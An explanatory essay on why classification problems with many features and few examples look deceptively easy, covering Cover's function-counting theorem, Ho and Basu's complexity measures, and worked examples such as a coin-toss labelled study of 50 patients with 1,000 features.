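# Why classification problems with many features and few examples look easier than they are

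## What makes a classification problem hard

Classification means sorting cases into known categories using measurements, such as deciding whether a tumour is benign or malignant, or whether a loan applicant is a good or bad risk. In machine learning, a program learns the sorting rule from cases whose category is already known. Researchers often have only a few such cases and many measurements of each, especially in medicine, though they would prefer the reverse. A very simple rule can then sort every known case correctly, which makes the problem look easy, but the rule may be worthless on new cases.

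Suppose a laboratory records 1,000 measurements for each of 50 patients. A researcher then labels each patient "ill" or "healthy" by tossing a coin, so the labels have nothing to do with the patients. A simple rule can still get all 50 labels right. It multiplies each measurement by a fixed weight, adds the results, and classifies the patient as ill if the total is above zero. This is possible because the rule has 1,000 weights to adjust and only 50 labels to match. That number of labels is far below the limit that the engineer Thomas Cover worked out in 1965, which *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) gives as twice the number of features. If the researcher labels a fifty-first patient by tossing the coin again, the rule has an even chance of being right.

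### The vocabulary, from the coin-toss study

Each of the 1,000 measurements is a *feature*, and d is the number of features. Each labelled patient is an *example*, and n is the number of examples available for working out the rule. The *feature-to-example ratio*, d/n, is 20 here.

A patient can be represented as a point in a *feature space*, with the patient's feature values as its coordinates. With two features, the point is a dot on a sheet of paper, and with three, it is a dot in a room. Nobody can picture a space with 1,000 features, but distances and angles in it follow the same formulas.

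The weighted-sum rule is a *linear classifier*. It computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b and assigns the class by the sign of the result. The x's are the patient's features, the w's are the weights, and b is a constant that shifts the cut-off. The points where the sum is zero form the boundary between the classes. This boundary is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three, and in general it is called a *hyperplane*. A labelled set is *linearly separable* if some hyperplane divides the classes without error.

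If a set is separable, infinitely many hyperplanes separate it. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, draw two different lines between the same two groups of points and ask which hyperplane to choose. A popular method, the support vector machine, picks the one with the largest *margin*, which is the distance from the hyperplane to the nearest training example. Every separating hyperplane classifies the 50 patients perfectly, but different hyperplanes can classify a new patient differently.

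A classification rule therefore has two error rates. *Training error* is the share of examples it gets wrong among those used to build it, and *test error* is the share it gets wrong among new examples from the same source. In the coin-toss study, the training error is zero and the test error is 50 per cent, apart from chance variation. *Generalisation* means accuracy on new examples, and *overfitting* means that a rule does well on its training examples but badly on new ones.

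Adding features can make a small set of ordinary data linearly separable, too. Bandeira and colleagues describe somebody who wants to tell pictures of cars from pictures of bicycles and has five of each. The amount of red in a picture is a natural first feature to try, but it probably won't separate the two groups. If the person keeps adding features, the ten pictures eventually become linearly separable and the training error reaches zero. But each extra feature also spreads the ten pictures more thinly through a larger space, so the finished rule may fail badly on a new picture.

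The usual countermeasure is *regularisation*, which penalises extreme weights while the program fits the rule. Logistic regression, for example, is a standard method that turns the weighted sum into a probability. On separable data, larger weights always push the predicted probabilities closer to 0 and 1, so the fitting procedure increases the weights without limit. Adding a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights stops this and singles out one solution. The penalty cannot add information to the data, so in the coin-toss study it would produce more moderate weights but the same 50 per cent test error.

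Real studies can have proportions like those in the example. Researchers who try to detect neurological disease from recorded speech turn each recording into hundreds or thousands of features, but according to *Digital medicine and the curse of dimensionality* (Berisha, Krantsevich and colleagues, 2021), their databases often hold only tens or hundreds of patients. The imbalance is greater in brain imaging, where a single scan can yield tens of thousands of values. The review *Structural and Functional Neuroimaging Biomarkers as Predictors of Psychosis Conversion* covers machine-learning studies with between 19 and 274 participants. Another review, *Computational predictive processing models of consciousness*, includes 30 studies of patients with disorders of consciousness, 16 of which had fewer than 50 patients.

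Radiomics studies, which compute large numbers of features from medical scans, can look easier than they are if we count only the features in the final model. *Overlooked and underpowered* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviews 116 such studies from 2023 and reports medians of 150 training patients and 14 final predictors. The researchers had reduced hundreds of features per patient to reach those final sets. If they used the patients' labels to choose which features to keep, the ratio of patients to final predictors understates the difficulty, because the search covered all the original features.

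### Three sources of difficulty

A high test error can have different causes, which call for different remedies. Ho and Basu (2002), in *Complexity Measures of Supervised Classification Problems*, set out to measure what makes classification problems difficult. *How Complex is your classification problem?* (Lorena, Garcia and colleagues, 2019), a later survey co-written by Ho, credits them with dividing the difficulty into three sources: ambiguous classes, an intricate boundary, and a sparse sample in a space of many dimensions. Most of the illustrations below come from a lecture by Ho (2003), *Geometrical Complexity of Classification Problems*.

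**Ambiguous classes.** In many typefaces the small letter "l" and the numeral "1" have the same shape, so no program given only the shape can tell them apart, however many examples it gets. Here the classes themselves overlap. In other cases the classes are distinct but the features are the wrong ones. For example, the shape of a seashell may well reveal its species, but not which hand somebody used to pick it up. Ho stresses that no classifier can solve either problem; the first needs context and the second needs better features.

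The *Bayes error*, the lowest error that any classifier can reach with the given features, measures how ambiguous a problem is. Suppose a text contains nine l's for every numeral 1, in a typeface that draws them identically. The best possible rule labels them all "l" and is wrong one time in ten, so the Bayes error is 10 per cent. According to *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026), the Bayes error depends only on the distribution that the data come from. A larger training set therefore doesn't lower it, but adding a feature, such as the neighbouring characters, might.

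**An intricate boundary.** If a point's two features are its position on a chessboard and its class is the colour of its square, every point has a definite class, so the Bayes error is zero. But a straight line across the board does barely better than guessing, because the true boundary runs around every square. Ho considers the simplest boundary that reaches the Bayes error and defines its complexity as the length of its shortest description. The worst case is a large set of points whose labels are assigned at random and then fixed, because the only way to describe the classes is to list the points one by one.

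The chessboard example shows that a problem can have a very short description (add the row number to the column number and see whether the result is even) and still be hopeless for a linear classifier. No general procedure can compute the length of a problem's shortest description, so Ho uses geometrical measures instead, such as how many points have their nearest neighbour in the other class. In practice, therefore, "intricate" means intricate for the kinds of boundary that ordinary classifiers draw.

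**A sparse sample in many dimensions.** Even when the classes are distinct and the boundary between them is simple, there may be too few examples to pin the boundary down. Covering a line of length 1 with points no more than 0.01 apart takes about 100 points. Bandeira and colleagues calculate that a grid with the same spacing in a five-dimensional cube takes 10¹⁰. Berisha and colleagues imagine a scientist who looks for mild cognitive impairment in speech using one measure of vocabulary, on which a participant can score high or low. Adding a measure of how much information the speech conveys makes four combinations possible. With 1,000 features there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 302 digits, and 50 patients can occupy at most 50 of them.

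When a problem has many features and few examples, most of the feature space consists of *blind spots*, Berisha and colleagues' term for connected regions without any examples. A classifier still assigns classes to new cases in these regions, but with no examples nearby, the result depends on the assumptions built into the method. Lorena and colleagues describe such classifications as arbitrary.

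Counting empty cells overstates the problem, however. An empty cell is harmless if no patient ever falls in it, and many combinations of measurements don't occur in living people. A method also doesn't need examples in every cell when the true boundary is simple. Berisha and colleagues note that if the boundary is a hyperplane and the program is restricted to hyperplanes, the number of examples it needs grows in proportion to the number of features, not exponentially. For 1,000 features that is still many more than 50 patients, but a hospital could collect that many.

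In practice, these sources of difficulty combine. A sparse sample causes the most trouble when the boundary between classes is intricate, because a long boundary takes more points to trace. If the sample misses most of the small pockets where one class occurs, an intricate problem looks simple. Ho therefore calls the complexity measured on a fixed training set *apparent complexity*. A sparse sample can also make a straight boundary look bent.

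### Two versions of the 50-by-1,000 case

To judge how informative a perfect training score is, we need cases where the right answer is known in advance, so we will use two versions of the invented study. Both have 50 patients, 1,000 features and two equally common classes. We keep the classes equally common because, as *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* points out, the error rate is a poor summary when one class is rare. If one patient in a hundred is ill, a rule that calls everybody healthy is 99 per cent accurate.

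In *Version A*, the coin-toss study, every feature varies from patient to patient, and the researcher labels each patient, including any new one, by tossing a coin. The label is unrelated to the features, so no rule can predict it better than chance, and the Bayes error is 50 per cent.

In terms of the three sources, version A is a case of total ambiguity. This differs slightly from the random labels in Ho's lecture, where every point has one permanent correct label and the difficulty lies in the boundary. The 50 training examples are each labelled only once, so nobody could tell the two set-ups apart from those examples alone. Someone who could examine the same patient twice would notice the difference, because in version A the second toss may disagree with the first.

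In *Version B*, the features differ between healthy and ill patients. The healthy patients form a Gaussian cloud: each feature follows a bell curve around the class average, with a variance of 1 and no correlation between features. The ill patients form a second cloud of the same shape, whose centre is 4 units from the first. The best boundary is the hyperplane halfway between the centres, at right angles to the line that joins them. Each centre is 2 standard deviations from this boundary, so the Bayes error is about 2.3 per cent, the share of each bell curve that falls on the wrong side.

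The general formula, a theorem in *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026), is Φ(−Δ/2), where Δ is the distance between the centres in standard deviations and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Some papers, including *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction* (Dobriban and Wager, 2015), define Δ as half the distance and write the formula as Φ(−Δ). When the centres are two standard deviations apart, both versions give Φ(−1).

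The 4 units are the total distance between the two class averages over all 1,000 features. If the difference is spread evenly, the averages are only about 0.13 apart in any single feature, and the best rule based on one feature is wrong 47.5 per cent of the time. Somebody who knew the right weights could still diagnose nearly everyone correctly by using a weighted sum of all 1,000 features. Version B therefore has hardly any ambiguity and the simplest possible boundary, so the sparse sample is the only serious source of difficulty.

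Real data are messier than either version. Ho warns that the assumption of Gaussian classes can be too strong, and version B is useful only because its best possible error is known exactly. Version A doesn't resemble ordinary data either. Ho and Basu compared a collection of real classification problems with random labellings and found that the real ones had markedly different structure. But a researcher with a promising score on a new data set of 50 patients doesn't know at the outset which version the data resemble more.

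In both versions, a hyperplane separates the 50 training patients without error, yet the best achievable error on new patients is 50 per cent in version A and 2.3 per cent in version B. Perfect separation of a training set therefore does not, by itself, show that a classification problem is easy.

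## Apparent complexity and true complexity

Ho distinguishes the apparent complexity of a training set from the true complexity of the underlying problem. True complexity is the complexity of the best class boundary, which a researcher could trace only with unlimited data. Each patient who enters a study can change the apparent complexity but not the true complexity.

Ho says that with only a fixed training set, we can do little to find out how far the apparent complexity is from the true complexity. Some inference is possible if we make modest assumptions about the geometry, for example that neighbouring points tend to share a class and that the boundary consists of flat pieces. But these assumptions help only near training examples.

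Macià Antolínez (2011) makes a similar distinction in *Data complexity in supervised learning*. She calls a class "apparently learnable" if an algorithm can find a rule that agrees with all the labelled examples. She says "apparently" because a program that simply memorises the examples would meet this definition and could still do badly on new cases. The coin-toss patients are apparently learnable in this sense.

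### How a sample can mislead in either direction

If we number the chessboard's columns and rows from 1 to 8, the black squares are those whose two numbers add up to an even number. Suppose somebody has seen only six squares, three black ones at (1,1), (3,1) and (2,4) and three white ones at (6,5), (8,3) and (7,8). The sum is at most 6 for these black squares and at least 11 for the white ones, so a diagonal line where the sum is 8.5 separates them perfectly. The problem then looks as simple as a classification problem can be.

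On the whole board, the same line classifies 36 of the 64 squares correctly, including the six it was built on. It gets 30 of the other 58 right, or 52 per cent. No line can classify more than 36 correctly, because the colours alternate along each row. The part of a row on one side of a line therefore has at most one extra square of either colour, and that extra square can have the colour we need in only four of the eight rows.

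In the first of two deceptions that Ho describes, the sample misses most of the isolated pockets, or subclasses, that make the problem complex. Medical data can have the same fault. For example, an illness might have five forms, each of which disturbs different measurements, and all 25 ill patients in a study might have one of the two most common forms. A simple boundary may separate these patients from the healthy ones, but the data include no examples of the other three forms. The rarer a form is, the more likely a small study is to miss it.

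A small sample can also make a simple problem look complex, because a straight boundary can seem bent to methods that rely on distances between points. The classes themselves remain linearly separable, since a hyperplane that separates the full set also separates any subset of it.

Suppose one class lies along a straight road and the other along a parallel road one kilometre away. A line between the roads separates the classes, however many points we sample. If we sample each road every 100 metres, every point's nearest neighbour is on its own road. If we instead sample each road every three kilometres, with the points on one road halfway between those on the other, each point is 3 kilometres from the next point on its own road but only 1.8 kilometres from the nearest point on the other road. A rule that copies the label of the nearest example then misclassifies every point when it has to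 classify that point from the others, and its boundary zigzags across both roads.

### Five measures of apparent complexity

Researchers have turned these ideas into measures that a program can compute from a training set. Ho's lecture uses 12 of them, and the survey by Lorena and colleagues comes with a software package that computes 22. Five of these measures matter here. I use the survey's versions, in which a higher value always means a harder problem.

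F1 measures how well the best single feature separates the classes. For each feature, we compute

r = Σ n_c (μ_c − μ)² / Σ (x_i − μ_c)²

where n_c is the number of examples in class c, μ_c is the feature's average in that class, and μ is its average over all the examples. The upper sum runs over the classes. The lower one runs over the examples and compares each value x_i with the average of its own class. Then F1 = 1 / (1 + the largest r). Ho's original version is the largest value of (μ₁ − μ₂)² / (σ₁² + σ₂²), where the σ² are the variances within the two classes, so there a high value means an easy problem. For the six sampled squares, the column number gives r = 9.4 and F1 is about 0.1. On the full board, black and white squares have the same average column and the same average row, so r is zero and F1 is 1, the hardest possible value.

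L2 is the training error of a linear classifier. It is zero for the six squares and at least 28/64, or about 44 per cent, for the full board. Any separable set has an L2 of zero, whether its margin is wide or narrow.

N3 is the error rate of the nearest-neighbour rule. The program gives each example the label of the closest other example, and N3 is the fraction of these labels that are wrong. The six squares have an N3 of zero. With one point at the centre of each of the chessboard's 64 squares, N3 is 100 per cent, because every point's closest neighbours have the other colour. If we instead scatter about 100 points at random over each square, N3 drops to about 5 per cent, because the closest neighbour of most points is now in the same square. Unlike a linear classifier, the nearest-neighbour rule can therefore learn the chessboard from enough examples.

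T2 is the ratio of features to examples, d/n. Ho originally defined it as n/d, but Lorena and colleagues inverted it so that sparser data would score higher. *Dimensionality Measures*, a documentation page for the software library problexity, also uses d/n.

T3 replaces the number of features with an estimate of the *intrinsic dimension*, the number of independent directions in which the data vary. Principal component analysis finds the direction of greatest variation, then the next greatest at right angles to the first, and so on. If the first d′ directions account for 95 per cent of the variation, T3 = d′/n. When 1,000 features are all mixtures of the same five underlying quantities, 50 examples give a T2 of 20 but a T3 of at most 0.1. *Pre-Deployment Complexity Estimation for Federated Perception Systems* (2026) also uses intrinsic dimension as its main measure of dimensionality, with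 the raw feature count as a supplement.

### What happens as features are added

Suppose we keep the number of patients at 50 and add features one at a time.

Adding features can only lower F1 or leave it unchanged, even if every new feature is noise, because F1 depends on the best feature and a longer list may contain a better one. The smallest training error that a hyperplane can achieve also can't rise, since the classifier can give a new feature a weight of zero. For 50 patients in general position, this error reaches zero by the time there are 49 features, whatever the labels.

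N3 can rise or fall as features are added. Useful features bring members of the same class closer together, while irrelevant ones add random amounts to every distance. Version B of our invented study shows how strong the second effect can be. If we measured the patients only along the line joining the two class centres, N3 would be about 3 per cent. With all 1,000 dimensions, the squared distance between two patients averages 2,000 if they belong to the same class and 2,016 if they don't. This distance typically varies by about 80 from pair to pair, so the difference of 16 is hard to detect, and N3 rises to roughly 40 per cent.

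T2 grows in proportion to the number of features. T3 may grow at first but stays below 1, because 50 points can vary in at most 49 independent directions. T3 is therefore about the same for 1,000 unrelated features as for a million.

The table gives approximate values for both versions of the study, assuming that the features in version A are independent and normally distributed, as they are within each class in version B.

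| Measure | Version A (coin-toss labels) | Version B (two separate clouds) |
|---|---|---|
| F1, best single feature | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| L2, linear training error | 0 | 0 |
| N3, nearest-neighbour error | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| T2, features per example | 20 | 20 |
| T3, components per example | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Bayes error, for comparison | 0.5 | 0.023 |

Only N3 differs between the versions, and the difference is too small to be useful. With 50 patients, chance alone typically shifts an error rate of this size by about seven percentage points. A researcher with only the first five rows could hardly tell a hopeless problem from one where 98 per cent accuracy is possible.

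### Why L2 and T2 disagree

The problem with 50 examples and 1,000 features has the lowest possible L2, which indicates an easy problem, but its T2 of 20 indicates a very hard one. For comparison, T2 is 0.03 for Iris, a classic data set with four measurements of each of 150 flowers. The two measures differ because adding features raises T2 but lowers L2 by giving the hyperplane more freedom. A low L2 can therefore result from the sparsity that T2 measures.

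Macià Antolínez warns against confusing the complexity of a problem with the capacity of a classifier, meaning the number of points it can split in every possible way. L2 depends on both. On the full chessboard, the hyperplane is a line with little capacity relative to 64 points, so its many errors reflect the complexity of the problem. In 1,000 dimensions, a hyperplane can split 50 points however they are labeled, so an L2 of zero reflects only the classifier's capacity. *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (2023) notes that in practice, when examples are spread thinly over a large feature space, many different models fit them about equally well.

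T2 has faults too. Ho objects that a simple ratio of features to examples is a poor measure of how densely the sample fills the space, because the volume of the space grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Suppose we divide each feature's range into ten intervals and always collect ten examples per feature, which keeps T2 at 0.1. With one feature, ten examples can cover all ten intervals. With two features, 20 examples can cover at most a fifth of the 100 cells. With ten features, 100 examples can cover at most one in a hundred million of the ten billion cells.

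This objection is decisive when the boundary is intricate and a method needs examples in every region. But the number of examples a linear classifier needs grows only in proportion to the number of features, so the simple ratio is the right kind of measure for linear classifiers.

More fundamentally, T2 ignores the labels. Lorena and colleagues call the measures in this group simplified and naive, and point out that they give no information about the boundary. A T2 of 20 therefore doesn't show that a problem is hard. I think T2 is more useful as a guide to how far we can trust L2.

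### The experiment with 844 real problems

In *Complexity Measures of Supervised Classification Problems*, Ho and Basu tested which measures could separate easy problems from hard ones, using three groups of problems whose difficulty they already knew.

The real problems came from 14 data sets in a public repository at the University of California, Irvine, each with at least 500 examples. Ho and Basu took every pair of classes within a data set as a separate two-class problem, which gave them 844 problems with 8 to 480 features. A linear programming procedure found a separating hyperplane for 452 of them. They treated these as the easy group because the weights of one hyperplane describe the whole boundary, in Ho's words, "as far as the training set is concerned". The other 392 formed the middle group.

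The hard group consisted of 100 artificial data sets with 1,000 points per class. The first set had one feature, the second had two, and so on up to 100. Every feature was a random number between 0 and 1, and the labels were random too. A good measure would put the separable problems at one end of its scale and the random ones at the other.

F1 and L2 were among the measures that best separated the three groups, although none separated them completely. Ho describes T2 as one of two measures that are especially weak on their own. T2 was also almost unrelated to the other measures. Its correlation was 0.16 with L2 and −0.04 with N3, whereas L2 and N3 had a correlation of 0.67 with each other. Ho and Basu concluded that at least two independent factors make a problem difficult.

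Some training sets had only two or three points, and for these N3 was very high even though a hyperplane separated the classes. If each class has one example, removing either leaves only an example of the other class, so the nearest-neighbour rule is always wrong. N3 is therefore 100 per cent, while L2 is zero. Ho calls this an artefact of the leave-one-out method, but adds that it shows how a single error rate can misrepresent the data.

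The random sets were also more spread out on the scales than one might expect, since none of their labels can be predicted. Ho attributes this mainly to apparent complexity. All the sets had 2,000 points, but each extra feature increased the volume to fill, so the sets with more features were sparser. A rough calculation for L2 supports this explanation. If we fit a linear classifier to such random labels by least squares, the expected training error is about 49 per cent with one feature and 41 per cent with 100, so the second problem looks easier even though its labels are just as random.

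### Were the separable problems really easy?

The experiment's weak point is its group of easy problems. Ho and Basu classed a problem as easy if its training set was linearly separable, but this criterion measures only apparent complexity. Their training sets ranged from 4,648 examples down to two, and any two different points are linearly separable.

The two-point sets were possible because the minimum of 500 examples applied to the whole data set, so a pair of rare classes could still produce a tiny problem. One of the 14 data sets describes abalone, a kind of shellfish. According to Macià Antolínez, it has 4,177 examples in 29 classes, the smallest of which makes up 0.02 per cent of the total, or a single animal. The collection is also less varied than its size suggests, because the 29 abalone classes can form up to 406 pairs, nearly half of the 844 problems, and a data set of printed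 letters adds 325 pairs from the 26 letters of the alphabet.

The choice of easy group also favours L2 over T2. Every problem in the group has an L2 of zero by definition, so L2 was bound to place the group at the easy end. If a set was separable only because it had few examples, T2 would correctly measure it as sparse, but the experiment would count this as a mistake. Ho gives only the range of sizes for the collection, so we can't tell how many of the 452 problems this affects. Still, T2's poor result is only weak evidence that sparsity doesn't matter.

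The hard group is limited in a different way because all its sets were densely sampled. Even the set with 100 features had 2,000 points, far above Cover's limit of twice the number of features (about 200 here), so a hyperplane could not separate its random labels. These problems therefore scored as hard on L2. If Ho and Basu had included a random set with 50 points and 1,000 features, it would have been separable and would have ranked among the easiest real problems on L2.

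These objections don't show that most of the 452 problems were hard. A typical pair of letters in that data set has about 1,500 examples and 16 features, and if a hyperplane separates so many points with so few features, the classes must have real structure. Lorena and colleagues also cite a later analysis of the Irvine repository in which only 3 per cent of the problems were challenging for the classifiers tested. The main finding, that real problems differ from random labellings, still holds. But the experiment doesn't justify treating separability as a sign of an easy problem when there are more features than examples.

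Lorena and colleagues start from the same assumption, that a linearly separable problem is simpler than one that needs a curved boundary, but they warn in their conclusion that "linear separability is often characteristic of sparse data sets". In their extreme case, a training set with one example from each class is separable whatever the underlying task. They add that having many features and few examples can make a problem "look simpler than it really is", so simple models may fail in regions the training set hardly covers. Ho had already noted briefly in the lecture, beside the definition of L2, that this measure may severely underestimate the true error when the training set is small.

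### Where the measures have been useful

How well a measure performs depends on the problems researchers test it on. In an earlier study of cancer gene expression, which Lorena and colleagues summarise, T2 and T3 were among the measures that best characterised how difficult the data sets were for classifiers. Such data typically have thousands of features and few patients, so sparsity is a more serious problem than in most of the Irvine collection. In a later study of similar data, however, the most informative measure for linear classifiers was L1, a close relative of L2 that adds up how far the misclassified points lie from the boundary.

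L2, the training error of a linear classifier, works well when examples greatly outnumber features. In *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming for Prediction and Classification of Target Variables*, Garrido Merchán (2026) asked language models to write the weights of small neural networks for data sets that mostly had a few hundred rows. Some of the networks had a hidden layer, which lets them form nonlinear boundaries. L2 predicted when this layer would improve the results, but an index that combined several complexity measures did not.

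The evidence for N3 comes from similar data. *Revisiting Data Complexity Metrics Based on Morphology for Overlap and Imbalance* (Pascual-Triana, Charte and colleagues, 2020) compared complexity measures with the performance of four classifiers on 23 real data sets. The classifiers did worse when N3 was higher, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.77 in absolute value when performance was measured by how well a classifier ranked the cases. But none of the data sets had more than 34 features, and all had about four or more examples per feature, so the result provides little evidence about studies with 20 features per example.

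Researchers most want a quick measure of difficulty when samples are small. *A Survey on Small Sample Imbalance Problem* (2025) recommends complexity measures and lists F1, L2 and N3, but no measure of features per example. Lorena and colleagues advise using several measures together, and T2, the number of features per example, is the obvious one to use with L2. When there are 20 features per example, an L2 of zero is no evidence of structure, because random labels would also be linearly separable. With 100 examples per feature they would not be, so an L2 of zero is strong evidence.

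## How random labels become separable

A single feature can separate random labels by chance, and so can a combination of features that don't separate them individually. Single features stop doing this beyond about 20 patients, but combinations can still do it with thousands.

### One lucky feature

If we rank five ill and five healthy patients by a feature that is pure noise, every arrangement of ill and healthy in the ranking is equally likely. There are 252 arrangements, the number of ways to choose five places out of ten for the ill patients. Two of them separate the classes perfectly, one with all the ill patients at the top and one with all of them at the bottom, so the probability of a perfect separation is 2/252, or about 0.8 per cent.

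Among 1,000 independent noise features, we should therefore expect about 8 perfect separators, and the chance of finding none is only about 1 in 2,900. In 20 of the 252 arrangements, some cut-off classifies at least nine of the ten patients correctly, so we should expect about 79 of the 1,000 features to look like excellent markers of the disease.

A single noise feature becomes much less likely to separate the classes perfectly as the number of patients grows. With ten patients in each class, there are 184,756 arrangements, and the expected number of perfect separators among 1,000 features drops to about 0.01. With 25 in each class, a laboratory would need to measure about 63 trillion noise features to expect one. This is why the best single feature in version A, the coin-toss study, had an F1 of only 0.8, even though a hyperplane separated the same patients without error.

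### Many features together

Suppose we require the weighted sum in version A to be exactly +1 for every ill patient and exactly −1 for every healthy one, which is stricter than requiring correct classifications. This gives 50 linear equations in 1,000 unknown weights. If the patients' measurements are linearly independent, as 50 sets of continuous noise measurements practically always are, 50 of the weights are enough to solve the equations, so a separating hyperplane exists however the patients are labelled.

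Robert Duin, a pattern-recognition researcher at Delft University of Technology, explains geometrically on the website 37steps why random labels become separable. We can always draw a hyperplane through 100 points in a 100-dimensional space. Slight rotations of the hyperplane then put each point on the side its label requires.

With fewer weights than examples, a linear model usually can't fit labels of +1 and −1 exactly. But a classifier only needs to get the sign right, so it can work with fewer features. Cover's theorem gives the exact number of labellings a linear classifier can separate.

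### Cover's function-counting theorem

There are 2ⁿ ways to give n points one of two labels. Let C(n,d) be the number of these labellings that a hyperplane through the origin can separate in d dimensions. The theorem is

C(n,d) = 2 × [ (n−1 choose 0) + (n−1 choose 1) + … + (n−1 choose d−1) ]

where (a choose k) is the number of ways to pick k things out of a, and is zero if k is larger than a.

The theorem assumes that the points are in *general position*, meaning that any d of them are linearly independent. In two dimensions, this means that no two points lie on the same line through the origin. Continuous measurements with independent noise meet this condition with probability one. The condition fails if, for example, one feature is the sum of two others. Häberle and Bölcskei point out that it usually fails when data concentrate on a low-dimensional structure. When it fails, fewer labellings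 are separable than the formula gives.

Each example divides the possible weight vectors into those that give it a positive score and those that give it a negative one. With two features, the weight vectors fill a plane, and each example cuts that plane with a line through the origin. Ten such lines cut the plane into 20 sectors, and each sector corresponds to one separable labelling, so C(10,2) is 20. *Geometrical Probability and Random Points on a Hypersphere* (Cover and Efron, 1967) traces the formula for the number of such regions to Jakob Steiner, who proved it for two and three dimensions in 1826, and to Ludwig Schläfli, who extended it to any number of dimensions.

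The proof in Cover's 1964 report, *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, which preceded the well-known 1965 paper, adds the points one at a time. Suppose we know C(n,d) and add a new point P. For any separable labelling of the old points, we consider all the hyperplanes that produce it.

If one of these hyperplanes passes through P, tilting it very slightly one way puts P on the positive side, and tilting it the other way puts P on the negative side. The old points stay on the same sides as before, so the old labelling extends to two separable labellings of n+1 points.

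If none of the hyperplanes passes through P, then P lies on the same side of all of them, and the old labelling extends to only one separable labelling that includes P. This is because if two of the hyperplanes had P on different sides, we could gradually move one to the other without misclassifying an old point, and it would have to pass through P on the way.

So C(n+1,d) equals C(n,d) plus the number of labellings that a hyperplane through P can produce. To count those, imagine looking along the line from the origin to P, so that the whole line shrinks to a dot. The space loses one dimension, and every hyperplane that contains the line becomes a hyperplane through the origin of the smaller space. There are C(n,d−1) labellings of this kind, which gives the recurrence

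C(n+1,d) = C(n,d) + C(n,d−1).

The starting values are C(1,d) = 2, because a single point can take either label, and C(n,0) = 0, because without features there is nothing to assign a weight to. The recurrence adds two neighbouring entries, as Pascal's triangle does, so the formula contains binomial coefficients. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, writes out the repeated substitution that leads from the recurrence to the formula.

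For n = 10 and d = 5, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 9 + 36 + 84 + 126) = 512, exactly half of the 1,024 labellings. Some other cases:

| Examples (n) | Features (d) | d/n | Separable labellings | All labellings | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 32 | 32 | 100% |
| 10 | 5 | 0.5 | 512 | 1,024 | 50% |
| 15 | 5 | 0.33 | 2,942 | 32,768 | 9% |
| 20 | 5 | 0.25 | 10,072 | 1,048,576 | 1% |
| 50 | 1,000 | 20 | 2⁵⁰ | 2⁵⁰ | 100% |

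The last row is version A. The 50 coin tosses could have come out in about 10¹⁵ ways, and for each outcome a hyperplane would have separated the two groups of patients.

### Why the change comes at two examples per feature

Dividing C(n,d) by 2ⁿ gives the probability that random labels are separable. This equals the probability of getting at most d−1 heads in n−1 tosses of a fair coin. When n = 2d, there are 2d−1 tosses, so "at most d−1 heads" means fewer heads than tails. An odd number of tosses can't produce a tie, so by symmetry the probability is exactly one half.

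Suppose randomly labelled patients join a study one by one until no hyperplane can separate them by label. Cover showed that the largest separable number of patients follows the same distribution as the number of fair-coin tosses needed to get d heads, where d is the number of weights in the classifier. The average is 2d, or two patients per weight. An engineer named Koford had already conjectured this figure, and Cover proposed it as the natural capacity of a linear classifier.

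The transition becomes sharper as the number of features grows. Orhan derives a bell-curve approximation which implies that, for large n, the share of separable labellings is approximately Φ((2d−n)/√n). With five features, the breaking point is 10 examples on average but often differs from that by three or more. With 1,000 features, it is 2,000 on average and typically varies by only about 45. With that many features, a coin-toss study with 1,900 patients would be separable about 99 per cent of the time, and one with 2,100 about 1.5 per cent.

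So far the hyperplane had to pass through the origin. An ordinary linear classifier also has a constant offset, b. We can treat b as the weight of an extra feature that equals 1 for every example, so the number of separable labellings becomes C(n,d+1). For ten examples and five features, the offset raises the share of separable labellings from 50 to 75 per cent. For the four corners of a square, 14 of the 16 labellings are separable with an offset. In the other two, diagonally opposite corners share a label and adjacent corners have different labels.

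Papageorgiou, Nomula and colleagues (2026) encountered this transition in *Fundamental limits of distributed multiclass classification from simple binary decisions*, while studying how to tell many classes apart with simple yes-or-no classifiers. One of their schemes splits the classes into two groups at random and keeps the split only if a hyperplane can separate the groups. The scheme works if the number of features is well above half the number of classes. Below half, the number of splits to try grows exponentially. For example, with 101 class centres and 25 features, only about one random split in 3.5 million is separable.

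Cover's count also applies to curved boundaries, as long as the equation of the boundary is a weighted sum of fixed functions of the measurements. The number of weights then replaces d. Suppose a researcher has 50 patients with ten measurements each and assigns their labels at random. A linear classifier with an offset has 11 weights and can separate about 2 in 100,000 of the possible labellings. If the researcher adds the squares of the ten measurements and their 45 pairwise products, the classifier has 66 weights and can separate every labelling, even though the researcher has taken no new measurements.

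None of this depends on how the measurements are distributed, as long as they are in general position. In *Gaussian Universality of Perceptrons with Random Labels*, Gerace, Krzakala and colleagues (2022) gave random labels to standard image datasets, including handwritten digits and items of clothing, and fitted linear classifiers to features computed from the images. For a given number of examples per feature, the training loss (a measure of how badly a classifier fits its training examples) was indistinguishable from the loss on Gaussian noise. Raw images can violate general position because some pixels are black in every picture. The number of linearly independent features then replaces d.

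### When the labels carry a signal

Cover's count applies to labels that are independent of the features. Separation is even easier when the labels depend on the features, and *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018) quantifies the difference.

They studied logistic regression without regularisation, in which the weights grow without limit if the data are separable. *Jeffreys-prior penalty for high-dimensional logistic regression* (2023) explains the usual terminology, in which the estimate "does not exist" if at least one of its components is infinite. Logistic regression therefore has a finite solution only when the data are not separable, and always has one then, apart from borderline cases with points exactly on the separating hyperplane.

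Candès and Sur assumed that the features are Gaussian and that a logistic model generates the labels. They let n and d grow together at a fixed ratio d/n. For two equally common classes, there is no finite solution if d/n is above the threshold

h = min over t of E[ max(tV − Z, 0)² ]

and there is one if d/n is below it, in both cases with a probability that approaches 1. Here E stands for the average. V is a patient's standardised value on the one combination of features that carries the signal, multiplied by the label (+1 or −1). Z is an independent standard normal number.

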